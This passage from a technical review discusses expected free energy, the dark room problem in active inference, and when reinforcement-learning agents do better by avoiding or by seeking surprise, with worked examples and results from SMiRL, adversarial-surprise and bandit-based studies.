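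Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, looked for an extension that keeps the two properties that make ordinary free energy useful. It should measure how far the agent's beliefs after an observation are from its model, and it should never be smaller than the surprise it stands in for. They found one and called it the free energy of the future:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi)=\sum_{o,s}q(o,s\mid\pi)\big[\ln q(s\mid o,\pi)-\ln\tilde p(o,s)\big],$$

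where $\tilde p(o,s)$ is the model that contains the preferences. The only difference from $G$ is that the agent's belief *after* the observation takes the place of its belief before it. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves exactly the information gain, so

$$G(\pi)=\mathrm{FEF}(\pi)-\text{information gain}.$$

On this account, expected free energy produces curiosity because its definition subtracts a term for curiosity. The more natural way of extending free energy to the future would not include that term.

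Millidge and colleagues go further and say that an agent using the free energy of the future would try "to explore as little as possible". They show that this quantity is the sum of an accuracy term and the information gain, so minimising it penalises learning. Their claim about exploration is too strong when the agent's beliefs are exact. An appendix to the same paper shows that the free energy of the future then equals expected surprise, which means that the accuracy term contains a reward for information that cancels the penalty. In the maze, the free energy of the future is lower for reading the light first (0.105 nats) than for guessing (1.204 nats). An agent that planned over its beliefs would still read about the food, because it can use that information, but it would not seek information for its own sake and so would have no reason to read about the locked room.

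The paper's other objection is harder to answer. Ordinary free energy is never smaller than surprise, so an agent that minimises it also limits its surprise. When the agent's beliefs are exact, expected free energy is expected surprise minus something that can't be negative, so it is never larger than expected surprise, and minimising it doesn't limit expected surprise. For example, when the animal switches from the food light to the locked-room light, its expected free energy drops from −0.59 to −1.57 nats while its expected surprise rises from 0.105 to 1.204 nats. Expected free energy can exceed expected surprise if the agent's beliefs are inaccurate enough, but Millidge and colleagues expect this mainly early on, before inference has improved those beliefs.

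A defender can reply that once the agent has learned everything it can, the information gain is zero and expected free energy equals expected surprise. By then, the agent may be much better at getting what it prefers. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical argument. But people give the same argument for adding a curiosity bonus to an ordinary reward, and active inference was supposed to make such additions unnecessary.

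Their own proposal is to minimise the KL divergence between the states and observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. This quantity contains the same information gain as $G$, and it becomes ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived, so one formula can cover both perception and planning. When the agent's beliefs are exact, however, it equals the risk term alone. This is KL matching again, with no penalty for ambiguity, so it rewards static as well as information.

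Da Costa and colleagues instead try to derive expected free energy from physics. They treat the agent and its environment as one random process, and show that the agent's more probable courses of action are those with lower expected free energy. They assume that the full course of outside events determines everything the agent observes and does. No observation is then ambiguous once the outside events are known, so the ambiguity term is always zero. The derivation therefore can't explain why an agent with noisy senses, the case designers care about, should avoid ambiguity.

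### Which preferences make an agent curious

An agent that minimises expected free energy may still not seek information. Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues show this in *Retrospective surprise* with the example of a doctor who thinks a patient has a disease with probability 0.6 and must choose between two tests. The informative test comes out positive for 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. The useless test comes out positive for 80% of people whether they have the disease or not.

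If the doctor doesn't care which result appears, the reference distribution for each test might be the doctor's own forecast for that test. Alternatively, both tests can share a single fixed reference, such as a 0.6 probability of a positive result.

| | Informative test | Useless test |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.19 nats | 0 |
| Expected surprise, forecast as reference | 0.69 nats | 0.50 nats |
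| Expected free energy, forecast as reference | 0.50 nats | 0.50 nats |
| Expected surprise, fixed reference | 0.69 nats | 0.59 nats |
| Expected free energy, fixed reference | 0.50 nats | 0.59 nats |

With the forecast as reference, a doctor who minimised expected surprise would order the useless test, because its result is easier to predict. A doctor who minimised expected free energy would have no preference. The informative test teaches the doctor more, but its result is less predictable by exactly the same amount, so the two effects cancel and leave only the ambiguity, which is the same for both tests. With the fixed reference, the effects no longer cancel, and the doctor would order the informative test. A reference that gives both results a probability of 1/2 has the same effect. Information-seeking therefore depends on preferences that don't change with the action the agent is considering.

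Strong fixed preferences can also outweigh curiosity. Once the probability of a positive result in the reference exceeds about 0.7, the doctor prefers the useless test because it comes out positive more often. A designer who wanted the doctor to find out the truth would have to give the test results nearly equal probabilities in the reference and put any preferences about health elsewhere.

Katahira and colleagues suggest another quantity, retrospective surprise, that might explain the informative choice. This is the surprise an observation would have if the agent recalculated its probability after learning from it. A positive result on the informative test has a surprise of 0.58 nats beforehand and 0.34 once the doctor has updated. On average, retrospective surprise is 0.39 nats for the informative test and 0.50 for the useless one, so a doctor who wanted results that make sense in hindsight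 would order the informative test. Expected free energy is never smaller than average retrospective surprise, which gives it an intuitive link to surprise, but the researchers say it remains unclear what an organism would gain from minimising retrospective surprise.

The same difficulty applies to the maze, where the first calculation left the colour of the light out of the expected surprise. Suppose the preferences must cover what the animal sees, which can be a blank wall, a blue light or a green light. If each has a probability of 1/3, looking at the wall has an expected free energy of 1.10 nats and looking at the light has 0.41, so the animal looks at the light. A designer might instead be neutral between the two *places*, giving the wall 1/2 and each colour 1/4. The wall then scores 0.69 nats and the light scores $1.39-0.69$, which is also 0.69, so the animal no longer prefers the light.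 Both sets of preferences are reasonable ways to say that the designer doesn't care where the animal looks.

In some models, information gain appears in the formula but has no effect on behaviour. In a linear-Gaussian model, states change in proportion to their causes and all noise follows a bell curve. If the senses are also equally noisy everywhere, every plan is equally informative. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) restores the effect by letting the noise depend on the state, so that observations are more precise in some states than in others.

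### One definition or several

Some versions of expected free energy define preferences over hidden states instead of observations. Risk then measures the mismatch between predicted and preferred states, and the ambiguity term stays the same. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) asked whether all the common formulas follow from one root definition. They considered four: the two standard forms for observations, the risk-plus-ambiguity form for states, and a rearrangement of the state form into entropy and energy.

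If the root is risk over observations plus ambiguity, the information-gain form is equal to it and the two state forms are upper bounds on it. This root connects all four forms, but nobody has rigorously justified it. If the root is risk over states plus ambiguity, it has a justification that starts by assuming the agent will reach its preferred states. But this root yields only the two state forms. The information-gain form, which people cite to explain curiosity, is only a lower bound on it.

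Connecting the forms also restricts what an agent can prefer. Suppose a food detector is right 60% of the time, and a designer wants it to read "food" with probability 0.8. Even if food were always present, the detector would read "food" only 60% of the time, so no preference about the food itself matches the designer's goal. The equations would require a probability of 2 for food and −1 for no food. The preferred probability of each reading must be between 0.4 and 0.6.

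Champion and colleagues applied this restriction to the observation-based definition in general in their 2024 version, but in the 2026 version they limit it to designs that need preferences over both states and observations. An agent with only one kind of preference can work well, but results about one formula don't automatically apply to an agent that uses another. The four formulas agree in the special case where every state produces its own unmistakable observation. Champion and colleagues add that Friston and others have derived this agreement for systems with almost no random fluctuation, and that those researchers keep the ambiguity term in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. Wanting agents to behave this way is a reason to include the term, but it isn't a derivation of the term.

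Champion and colleagues leave open whether agents behave differently under the two risk terms, but an example shows that they can. Suppose the preferences give food a probability of 0.9, which with the same detector implies a preferred probability of 0.58 for the reading "food". One plan leads to food for certain, and another leads to it three times in four. The certain plan has the lower risk over observations (0.0008 nats against 0.0018) but the higher risk over states (0.105 against 0.092). Ambiguity is the same for both plans, so an agent that uses risk over observations would choose the certain plan, and an agent that uses risk over states would choose the other.

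### Putting curiosity in explicitly

Recent work mostly tries to reproduce the behaviour of expected free energy with ordinary inference by adding what ordinary inference lacks. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) motivates this by arguing that if all behaviour comes from minimising free energy, plans should too, rather than coming from a separately engineered procedure. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) describes a method that multiplies the agent's model by extra factors called epistemic priors. These factors produce the agent's curiosity by making a plan more probable in the model if it leads to informative states or resolves ambiguity. Minimising ordinary free energy in the enlarged model is then equivalent to minimising a bound on expected free energy.

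Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, adds the drive for information as a condition instead. The agent minimises a form of free energy, but its plan must yield at least as much information as the entropy of its preferences. In the maze, preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the 0.69 nats from reading the light would be enough. When the condition doesn't limit the plan, the agent has no drive for information. At one particular strength of the condition, the solution is the same as for expected free energy.

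## Why a surprise minimiser would leave a dark room

In a dark, silent room where nothing changes, an agent can predict almost everything it senses. If its only aim is to minimise surprise, it should find such a room and stay there until it starves. This is the dark room problem, the best-known objection to surprise minimisation.

The dark-room objection holds exactly for an agent that learns its reference distribution from its own observations. The longer the agent stays in the room, the closer its average surprise gets to the entropy of its observations there, which is zero because they never change. If the set of possible observations is finite, no other place can give a lower average surprise in the long run.

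In *The Problems with Prediction*, Andrew Sims (2017) distinguishes three complaints that are all called the dark room problem. The first is that a surprise minimiser should avoid stimulation altogether. The second is that even an agent with richer expectations would never play, explore or seize an unusual opportunity. The third is that a theory is empty if it can escape these difficulties by adding whatever expectations it needs. The complaints need separate answers, because a reply that explains why the agent would leave the room may not explain why it would play, and may make the theory emptier.

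### Why hunger doesn't help

Predictable hunger would not make an agent leave the room if all it does is minimise surprise. Sun and Firestone quote Colin Klein's observation that someone lying in the room with closed eyes could predict perfectly well that their hunger would get worse until they died. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.99 to being slightly hungrier each hour than the hour before. Each hour of starvation then adds 0.01 nats of surprise, while an unexpected meal would add at least 4.61.

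The answer is a little different for SMiRL, which scores how familiar a state is rather than how predictable it was. Suppose the agent can sense five levels of hunger and has spent ten hours fully fed. If it estimates probabilities with add-one smoothing, another fed hour has a surprise of 0.31 nats and the first hour of hunger has 2.71, so the agent has a reason to eat. However, an agent that had spent those ten hours starving would have the same reason to refuse a meal, and an agent without a hunger sensor would have no reason to do either.

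### A creature that expects light and food

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection through a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston answers that a dark room is unsurprising only to a creature whose model predicts darkness. Some animals have evolved to live in caves and do stay in the dark. A creature that expects light and food would find the room surprising and leave.

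This reply uses the difference between entropy and average surprise. Suppose a creature has a fixed reference distribution that gives darkness a probability of 0.05 and divides the rest equally among a meadow, a river, a wood and a nest.

| Way of life | Entropy | KL divergence | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the dark room | 0 | 3.00 nats | 3.00 nats |
| Always in the meadow | 0 | 1.44 nats | 1.44 nats |
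| Equal time in all four other places | 1.39 nats | 0.05 nats | 1.44 nats |

The creature leaves the dark room for the meadow, but then has no reason to move on. In *A nice surprise?* (2017), Clark calls this the Boredom Trap, in which the agent survives but spends its life collecting sensations it already expects. A KL-matching agent would move about, because that lowers its divergence from 1.44 nats to 0.05. To do the same, an agent that minimises expected surprise would need expectations about whole sequences of places, with a low probability for staying put. Friston means something like this when he says that a creature shaped by a changing world must have a model that includes wandering.

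Thornton objects that surprise depends on how an agent interprets its sense data, which the theory doesn't specify. If the agent may use any interpretation, the claim that it minimises surprise becomes "true by definition". If it uses no interpretation and goes by the raw frequencies of its sense data, it should head for the nearest dark room.

To show how much the interpretation matters, Thornton imagines four robot cameras whose job is to film a football match from good angles. All four minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. An elephant on the pitch then appears as a pink blob in a corner of the picture.

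| Robot | Source of its probabilities | Response to the blob |
|---|---|---|
| MIN1 | How light falls on solid objects | Moves about to sharpen the blob's edge, and hits a barrier |
| MIN2 | Statistics of the image itself, with blobs the least surprising | Does nothing |
| MIN3 | Textures formed by neighbouring pixels | Wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room |
| MIN4 | Events in the real world, including the rules of football | Flees |

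None of the robots films the match. Friston replies that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a robot designer would select it. Clark asks what the robots' job is and over what period to judge them, since the theory doesn't seem to specify either. Friston says the job is simply to keep free energy low over time.

That may be a fair description of survival, but it would be a bad way to choose a camera. To get good footage, the designer has to judge the robots by their footage. MIN2 is the least surprised of the four by the elephant because it is indifferent to everything the designer cares about.

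### The comparison with behaviourism

Sun and Firestone accept that a creature that predicts it won't linger in dark rooms has a reason to leave them. They object that predictions about oneself could explain any behaviour at all, and compare this with a 1950s dispute about behaviourism. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, in which rewarding consequences make an action more frequent. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do without a reward. People talk to themselves and play music in private, for example, and children imitate the noise of cars and aeroplanes. Skinner explained these activities by saying that people find them rewarding and so reinforce themselves.

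Chomsky replied that this claim was either false or trivial. Talking to oneself may not be rewarding in any ordinary sense, and if "rewarding" covers whatever people do, the word explains nothing. Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to self-prediction. Perhaps people dance because they predict that they won't stand still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good. Either people don't make such predictions, or defenders of the theory can supply one for every action after the event.

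The mathematics supports the charge. Clark acknowledges, citing a 1981 theorem, that any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior expectations. The fact that utilities and probabilities can be translated into each other supports the same conclusion.

Friston defends the principle by accepting that it is a tautology and comparing it to natural selection, where organisms survive because they are fit and count as fit because they survive. Sims finds the comparison helpful, since hardly anyone doubts that natural selection is an empirical theory. He also takes seriously Klein's worry that a tautology can't explain why anything happens, and suggests that the principle may be an idealisation like the frictionless plane, false if taken literally but useful for building theories of particular mechanisms.

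In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) similarly call the free energy principle a framework that is valuable for the testable hypotheses it generates. Sun and Firestone reply that reinforcement isn't a falsifiable hypothesis either. But the claim that reinforcement explains everything about people turned out to be false, and some defenders of free energy make an equally broad claim.

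Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that the theory becomes testable once someone specifies an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, because everything the organism does afterwards must follow from these. They add that ordinary explanations, such as saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable, are circular too.

They are right that an explanation by desire is just as empty as one by expectation if the only evidence for it is the action. Both need an independent measurement. The snack experiment had one, because the students rated the snacks separately from choosing between the lotteries. But nobody has a list of the expectations people start with, so the human test that Van de Cruys and colleagues describe is still a long way off.

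### A room that meets every need

Van de Cruys and colleagues also say that the expectations that drive an agent out of the room are optimistic. A body, for example, goes on expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and this keeps the animal looking for food. As evidence that optimism is useful, they mention that most people think they are better than average at complex tasks, and that people with clinical depression seem more realistic and less motivated.

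Sun and Firestone respond by adding a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. This "Homeostatic Room" fulfils every bodily expectation, so a surprise minimiser should stay there, but a person would still want to get out. A defender of surprise minimisation can add optimistic predictions about meeting friends and going on hikes, but that brings back Sun and Firestone's objection that what counts as optimistic depends on what the person wants.

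A robot's equivalent of the Homeostatic Room is a charging dock. A delivery robot whose preferences cover only its battery level and temperature would drive to the dock and stay there, exactly as its preferences specify. The designer can fix this by also giving a high probability to delivered parcels. Nobody needs to explain where that expectation came from or whether it is really a desire, because the designer put it there to get parcels delivered.

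Unusual good fortune causes a similar problem. Sims quotes two examples from the neuroscientists Gershman and Daw. If animals and people preferred what they were used to, a wolf that suddenly had far more deer than usual would eat only its normal amount, and a person who had always been poor and found a winning lottery ticket would refuse the prize. Sims suggests that a deeper expectation, such as having enough to eat, outweighs the unfamiliarity of being rich. That works only if the deeper expectation survives a lifetime of poverty. Sims asks why such expectations don't change with the evidence, and thinks many of them must be innate.

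### Surprise in the long run

Leaving the room may surprise the agent at first but reduce its surprise later. Seth and colleagues argue that an agent that minimises prediction error over a long period has to learn about its environment, so it will be curious and leave. They express this through expected free energy, which rates a plan more highly if it is likely to yield information.

The argument has a gap if the room is certain to stay dark, because the agent can already predict everything that will happen there, and learning about the outside world can't improve on that. Long-term prediction gives the agent a reason to leave only if the room might change, for example because the roof could fall in, or if the agent has preferences that the room can't satisfy. Otherwise, the credit for information is its only reason to leave. Seth and colleagues say that this credit arises naturally from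 the mathematics. However, *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which three of those four researchers also wrote, found that the standard formula produces curiosity because it subtracts a term for it.

Sun and Firestone raise two other objections. They ask how long the long run is (a day, a lifetime or the history of a species), because the theory can fit almost any behaviour if its defenders can choose the period after seeing the behaviour. They also point out that people replay favourite songs and reread poems they love, though they have little left to learn from them, and that a terminally ill person may finally take the trip they had always wanted to take, with little time to use what they learn. Seth and colleagues had conceded that their approach might not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail, but called such behaviour rare. Sun and Firestone think art, adventure and kindness are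 central to human life.

Rereading a familiar poem is hard to explain as a way to learn, but an agent that avoids surprise could still do it, because familiar words are unsurprising. This wouldn't explain why it chose the poem over an equally familiar bus timetable. A person's last trip to somewhere new is harder to explain, because the place is unfamiliar and they will hardly use what they learn there. Both choices are easy to explain if the person simply likes poems and travel.

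Clark shows that curious agents can get trapped too. An agent rewarded for successfully predicting more and more could spend its life arranging coloured tiles into ever larger patterns. An agent rewarded for steady improvement would never leave a screen that offered endless, fairly easy puzzles. Clark believes every goal defined purely in terms of information has a trap of this kind.

In his view, people mostly avoid these traps because human culture keeps producing new books, games and theories to learn about. This is plausible, but it means that much of the explanation lies in people's surroundings rather than in the drive itself. A robot in a warehouse can't count on a similar supply of new things to learn.

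### Two attempts to dissolve the problem

Christopher King, in *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get*, thinks most replies to the dark room problem address the wrong kind of surprise. On his reading, an agent minimises the surprise of what it senses now, whereas sitting in a dark room would lower its future surprise. The agent can immediately change only its own action, which counts as one of its observations, so it takes whichever action is least surprising given its model and preferences.

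King's example has a dark room on the left and a room with delicious but unknown food on the right. Suppose the agent predicts with probability 0.9 that it will go right, and the food is equally likely to be any of a hundred dishes. Going right has a surprise of 0.11 nats, and seeing the dish adds another 4.61. Going left has a surprise of 2.30 nats, with none afterwards. The total is lower on the left, but King's rule counts only the surprise of the action, so the agent goes right. It would still go right if the food room also contained a screen full of random numbers.

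This stops the room's predictability from affecting the choice, but the choice then depends entirely on the 0.9, which King gets from the agent's liking for food. If the agent instead estimated the probability from its own past, and had gone left nine times out of ten, the same rule would send it left again. So King's rule needs a source of preferences as much as Friston's reply does.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, blame the paradox mainly on the traditional assumption that an agent should have an accurate model of the world. A simulated robot from their earlier paper, *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017), shows how an agent can manage without one. The robot has two light sensors and two wheels, and its model predicts that each wheel will turn at a speed that matches the brightness at the opposite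 sensor. No law of nature links wheel speed to brightness, but the robot makes the prediction true by turning its wheels at the predicted speed. This steers it towards a lamp and makes it speed up as it gets close.

The robot's free energy falls to a minimum after about 0.05 seconds, but the robot takes about two seconds to get to the lamp, so reaching the light isn't its target. When Baltieri and Buckley weighted the robot's wheel-speed readings much more heavily than its expectations, the robot stopped moving.

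The robot example supports their point that the expectations behind an action need not describe the world accurately. But the robot wouldn't necessarily leave a dark room. In complete darkness both sensors would read zero, apart from noise, so the robot would expect its wheels to be still and would stay where it was. An inaccurate model makes an agent leave the room only if the model's expectations require the agent to move, so a designer still has to choose those expectations well.

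### Which agents would leave

An agent with fixed prior preferences will leave if its preferences make darkness improbable and it knows of a way to reach something better. Friston's reply works for this agent because its preferences don't change while it sits in the dark. The creature in the earlier example still has a surprise of 3.00 nats at every step after a thousand hours. The appeal to optimism also works, because *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* uses "optimism bias" to mean giving preferred sensations a higher probability. Long-term planning helps too, because the agent may have to explore before it can find what it prefers.

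The triviality objection does not count against this agent, because its designer is supposed to choose its expectations. The objection applies to theories of the mind, since a psychologist has to discover what people expect, and a theory that lets the psychologist choose the expectations freely explains nothing. Da Costa and colleagues argue that, given suitable predictions and preferences, active inference can reproduce the behaviour of any reinforcement-learning agent that satisfies their assumptions, and that a user can write an agent's goals into its model explicitly. This flexibility lets the designer specify a wide range of behaviour, but the designer may write a bad specification, like the one that left the delivery robot in its dock.

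Friston's reply is much weaker for an agent that learns its expectations only from its own history. Suppose the agent has seen each of four outdoor scenes 25 times and has never seen darkness. With add-one counts, its first dark observation has a surprise of 4.65 nats, compared with 1.40 for another outdoor scene, so at first the reply seems to work. But after 26 dark observations, darkness is the least surprising thing the agent could see, so if it had been locked in for that long, it would have no reason to leave when the door opened.

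With a long enough horizon, the agent would even enter the dark room voluntarily, although long-term planning is supposed to get an agent out. Over about a hundred steps, its total surprise is lower sitting in the dark than going round the four scenes. The surprise minimiser that stood still in an unchanging maze behaved similarly. Active inference agents can have this problem too, because designers can let them learn their preferences, as *Active inference* (2019) points out.

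Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, addressed the dark room problem in an agent that builds its model by rewarding itself for correct predictions. While the agent explores, it prefers whatever its model predicts it will encounter next, averaged over its possible actions. The expected free energy of an action then reduces to a KL divergence between the outcomes predicted for that action and those predicted on average. Pazem and colleagues note that an agent that minimised this divergence would stay where it expects the least surprise.

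The trap appears in a simple case where staying and leaving never lead to the same state. The score of each action is then $-\ln\pi(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes it. An agent that stays nine times out of ten gives staying a score of 0.11 nats and leaving a score of 2.30, so it keeps staying. This is King's rule with habit in place of a liking for food.

Pazem and colleagues solved the problem by reversing the sign of one parameter, so that the agent favours the actions with the highest scores. The agent in the example would then try the door. Once it has explored enough to have a good model, the designers give a target observation a high probability, and the agent works out how to reach it. The agent therefore leaves the room to seek information and later to satisfy a fixed preference, and its designers had to add both goals to the aim of avoiding surprise.

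## Which environments suit avoiding surprise and which suit seeking it

Avoiding surprise suits environments that keep changing on their own, such as Tetris, where pieces keep falling. An agent trained to avoid surprise learned to play it almost perfectly. In a dark room, where nothing happens, the same objective keeps an agent sitting still. Agents that seek surprise explore quiet environments well but can get stuck in busy ones.

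### Stable and unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues call an environment stable if the agent stays close to where it started unless it takes coordinated, purposeful actions, as in a maze with fixed walls. In an unstable environment, such as Tetris, unexpected events keep happening even if the agent does nothing purposeful.

An agent in a static maze can make its observations perfectly predictable by standing still, so it learns nothing by avoiding surprise. If it seeks surprise, it has to keep walking to squares it has rarely visited, and it eventually finds the exit. In Tetris, a surprise-seeking agent keeps seeing new patterns even when it plays badly, so only an agent that avoids surprise has to learn to play well. An agent learns most from the drive that its environment doesn't already satisfy, which is why either drive can produce skill.

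Berseth and colleagues argue that realistic environments are mostly unstable, since other agents and natural forces supply plenty of novelty. But many machines will face both stable and unstable conditions. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a butler robot that does the same chores every day until it has to put out a fire. Its designer couldn't choose between avoiding and seeking surprise by classifying the house once as stable or unstable.

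### Why surprise seekers watch static

Researchers call a surprise seeker's attraction to random displays, such as television static, the noisy-TV problem. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, work out how strong the attraction is. They assume that each observation reveals which state the agent is in, although one state may produce many different observations. The entropy of the observations then has two parts:

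$$H(\text{observations})=H(\text{states})+\sum_s\mu(s)\,h(s),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the share of its time the agent spends in state $s$, and $h(s)$ is the entropy of the observations that state produces. If the agent can divide its time freely, the total is highest when

$$\mu(s)=\frac{e^{h(s)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{h(s')}}.$$

This is the softmax again, with noise in place of utility. Suppose there are ten rooms. Nine never change, and the tenth has a television with ten pixels that turn black or white at random. The television's entropy is $10\ln 2=6.93$ nats, so its room has a weight of $e^{6.93}$, or 1,024, and each of the other rooms has a weight of 1. The agent should therefore spend 1,024/1,033 of its time, or 99.1%, in front of the television. With twenty pixels the figure is above 99.999%.

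An agent that minimises the same total picks one quiet room and stays there. Neither agent explores the building.

### The entropy-gap test

Berseth and colleagues propose a way to measure how unstable an environment is. They train a surprise avoider (SMiRL) and a novelty seeker (RND, which rewards states unfamiliar to a neural network), and compare the entropy of the states each one visits with that of an agent that acts at random. In a stable environment, the novelty seeker should raise entropy a lot while the avoider can hardly lower it. In an unstable one, the avoider should have the much larger effect. The relative entropy gap is the sum of the two differences, and a negative gap favours avoiding surprise.

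| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise avoider minus random | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

(The paper's appendix prints three of its gaps beside the wrong games. The entropies listed there match the values above, apart from small differences for DefendTheLine and River Raid.)

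DefendTheLine, Tetris and Berzerk fit the theory well. The other rows show why a designer should look at the two differences and not just their sum. Gravitar's gap is close to zero because both drives have large effects that nearly cancel. River Raid's is close to zero because both agents moved entropy in the wrong direction, so at least one probably didn't learn to do what it was rewarded for. The sizes are also hard to compare across games, because the entropy depends on how many screen features the model scores.

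A negative gap doesn't guarantee a good score either. Fickinger and colleagues later found that SMiRL did badly in Space Invaders because it kept entropy low by hiding from the enemies. The test also requires training both agents first, so it is more useful for explaining why a drive worked than for predicting whether one will.

### An agent that picks its own drive

Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that runs a similar comparison while it learns. They treat the choice of drive as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent has to find the best of several options by trying them. The two options here are avoiding surprise and seeking it, and the agent commits to one for a whole episode. It picks the option with the better average result so far, after adding a bonus for whichever it has tried less.

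The result of an episode can't be a game score, because the agent never receives one. Instead, it is

$$f=\left|\frac{H_{\text{agent}}-H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|,$$

where $H_{\text{agent}}$ is the entropy of the distribution fitted to that episode's states and $H_{\text{random}}$ is the average for an agent that acts at random. If random behaviour gives an entropy of 10 nats, avoiding surprise brings it down to 6, and seeking surprise brings it up to 12, then the results are 0.4 and 0.2, and the agent settles on avoiding surprise.

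A very different entropy from a random agent's doesn't always mean that an agent is exerting control, although Hugessen and colleagues reason that it must, because a random agent can't respond to what it observes. An agent that stands still in a maze doesn't respond to anything either, yet its entropy differs from a random agent's by 100%. The formula also gives the two drives different maximum scores. The entropy of a finite list of outcomes can't fall below zero, so avoiding surprise can never score more than 1, but seeking it can score much more if random behaviour has a low entropy. If both drives could reach their limits, avoiding surprise would score higher only where the random agent's entropy was more than half the maximum.

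The researchers trained each kind of agent five times per environment. MinAtar is a set of five simplified Atari games.

| Environment | Drive the agent settled on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Seeking | Consistently finds the goal |
| Tetris | Avoiding | Survives to the end of the game |
| Butterflies, large map | Avoiding | Catches more than half of the butterflies |
| Butterflies, small map | Seeking | Learns the drive that avoids butterflies |
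| MinAtar Freeway and Breakout | The one that changes entropy more | Scores comparable to those of an agent trained on the game's reward |
| MinAtar Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix | The one that changes entropy more | Entropy control has little to do with the game's reward |

The method was designed to produce results like those in the maze and Tetris, since no single fixed drive succeeds at both. The MinAtar games are a fairer test because the researchers didn't choose them for their entropy. In Seaquest and Space Invaders, an agent trained on the reward had about the same entropy as a random one. Playing well therefore didn't change entropy much, so an agent that could only choose between raising and lowering entropy had little guidance on how to play well.

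In the original Atari version of Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the adaptive agent learned from the screen image and scored slightly higher than the pure surprise seeker. The agent trained on the reward scored higher than both, and the pure surprise avoider scored zero. Hugessen and colleagues take this as a hint that mixing the drives can produce behaviour that neither produces alone, but a slight advantage in one game is weak evidence.

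Fickinger and colleagues had reported that SMiRL did well in Freeway, because low entropy there goes with not being hit by cars. Both accounts make sense, since the agent can also avoid cars by never leaving the kerb. The two groups used different learning algorithms, which may explain why one surprise-avoiding agent crossed the road and the other didn't. Knowing the game is evidently not enough to predict whether seeking or avoiding surprise will work.

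### Why the agent avoided the butterflies

The small butterfly map shows a more basic problem, which the researchers examined by varying the number of butterflies on the large map. At the highest densities, the adaptive agent chose to seek surprise, so it avoided the butterflies it was supposed to catch. At middling densities, it switched between seeking and avoiding surprise. It settled on avoiding surprise only when butterflies were very scarce, and then it caught nearly all of them.

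A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each flying butterfly adds one unit of entropy and each caught butterfly adds none. Suppose also that a perfect surprise avoider catches every butterfly and a perfect surprise seeker catches none.

| Butterflies | Caught by a random agent | Random entropy | Result for avoiding surprise | Result for seeking surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
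| 40 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |

The bandit rewards results that differ greatly from a random agent's. On a crowded map, a random agent catches most of the butterflies by chance, so catching the rest makes less difference than catching none. The agent therefore leaves the butterflies alone and fails where the task is easiest. An agent that only minimised surprise would have caught them at any density.

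The formula measures how much the agent can control entropy, not what the designer wants it to do with that control. A more accurate estimate of entropy wouldn't help, because the agent on the crowded map has correctly identified the direction in which it has more influence.

### Using both drives together

Adding a reward for seeking surprise to a reward for avoiding it doesn't combine the two drives if both rewards come from the same measure of surprise. A bonus of 3 per nat and a penalty of 1 per nat make a net bonus of 2 per nat. Designers who want both drives therefore have to separate them.

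Fickinger and colleagues assign avoiding surprise and seeking it to two policies that take turns controlling one body. The Control policy receives SMiRL's reward, and the Explore policy receives the negative of whatever Control earns during its next turn. Explore gains nothing by leaving the body in front of a noisy television if Control can walk away before the surprise counts, so it has to find situations that Control can't easily make less surprising.

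They prove that Explore will then cover the environment, provided that Control can always reach a state with minimal noise within its turn. "Cover" here means only that every state is within one turn's travel of somewhere the agent visits. In grid worlds with four rooms, some empty and some with flashing lights, the paired policies visited all the rooms during training, while SMiRL stayed in empty rooms or turned to face a wall. The pair also outscored all the rival methods in three of four Atari games without training on the scores. Control also learned to lock a door so that Explore couldn't return to a noisy room, which shut off part of the world that the pair was meant to explore.

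Zhao and colleagues use a single network with two sets of skills. Each skill is a behaviour that the network produces when given a particular extra input. In the first half of each training episode the agent practises skills that seek surprise, and in the second half it practises skills that avoid it. Afterwards, it can use any of these skills to learn a task with an explicit reward, so the experiments test whether the two drives prepare the agent to learn from a reward, not whether they can replace the reward.

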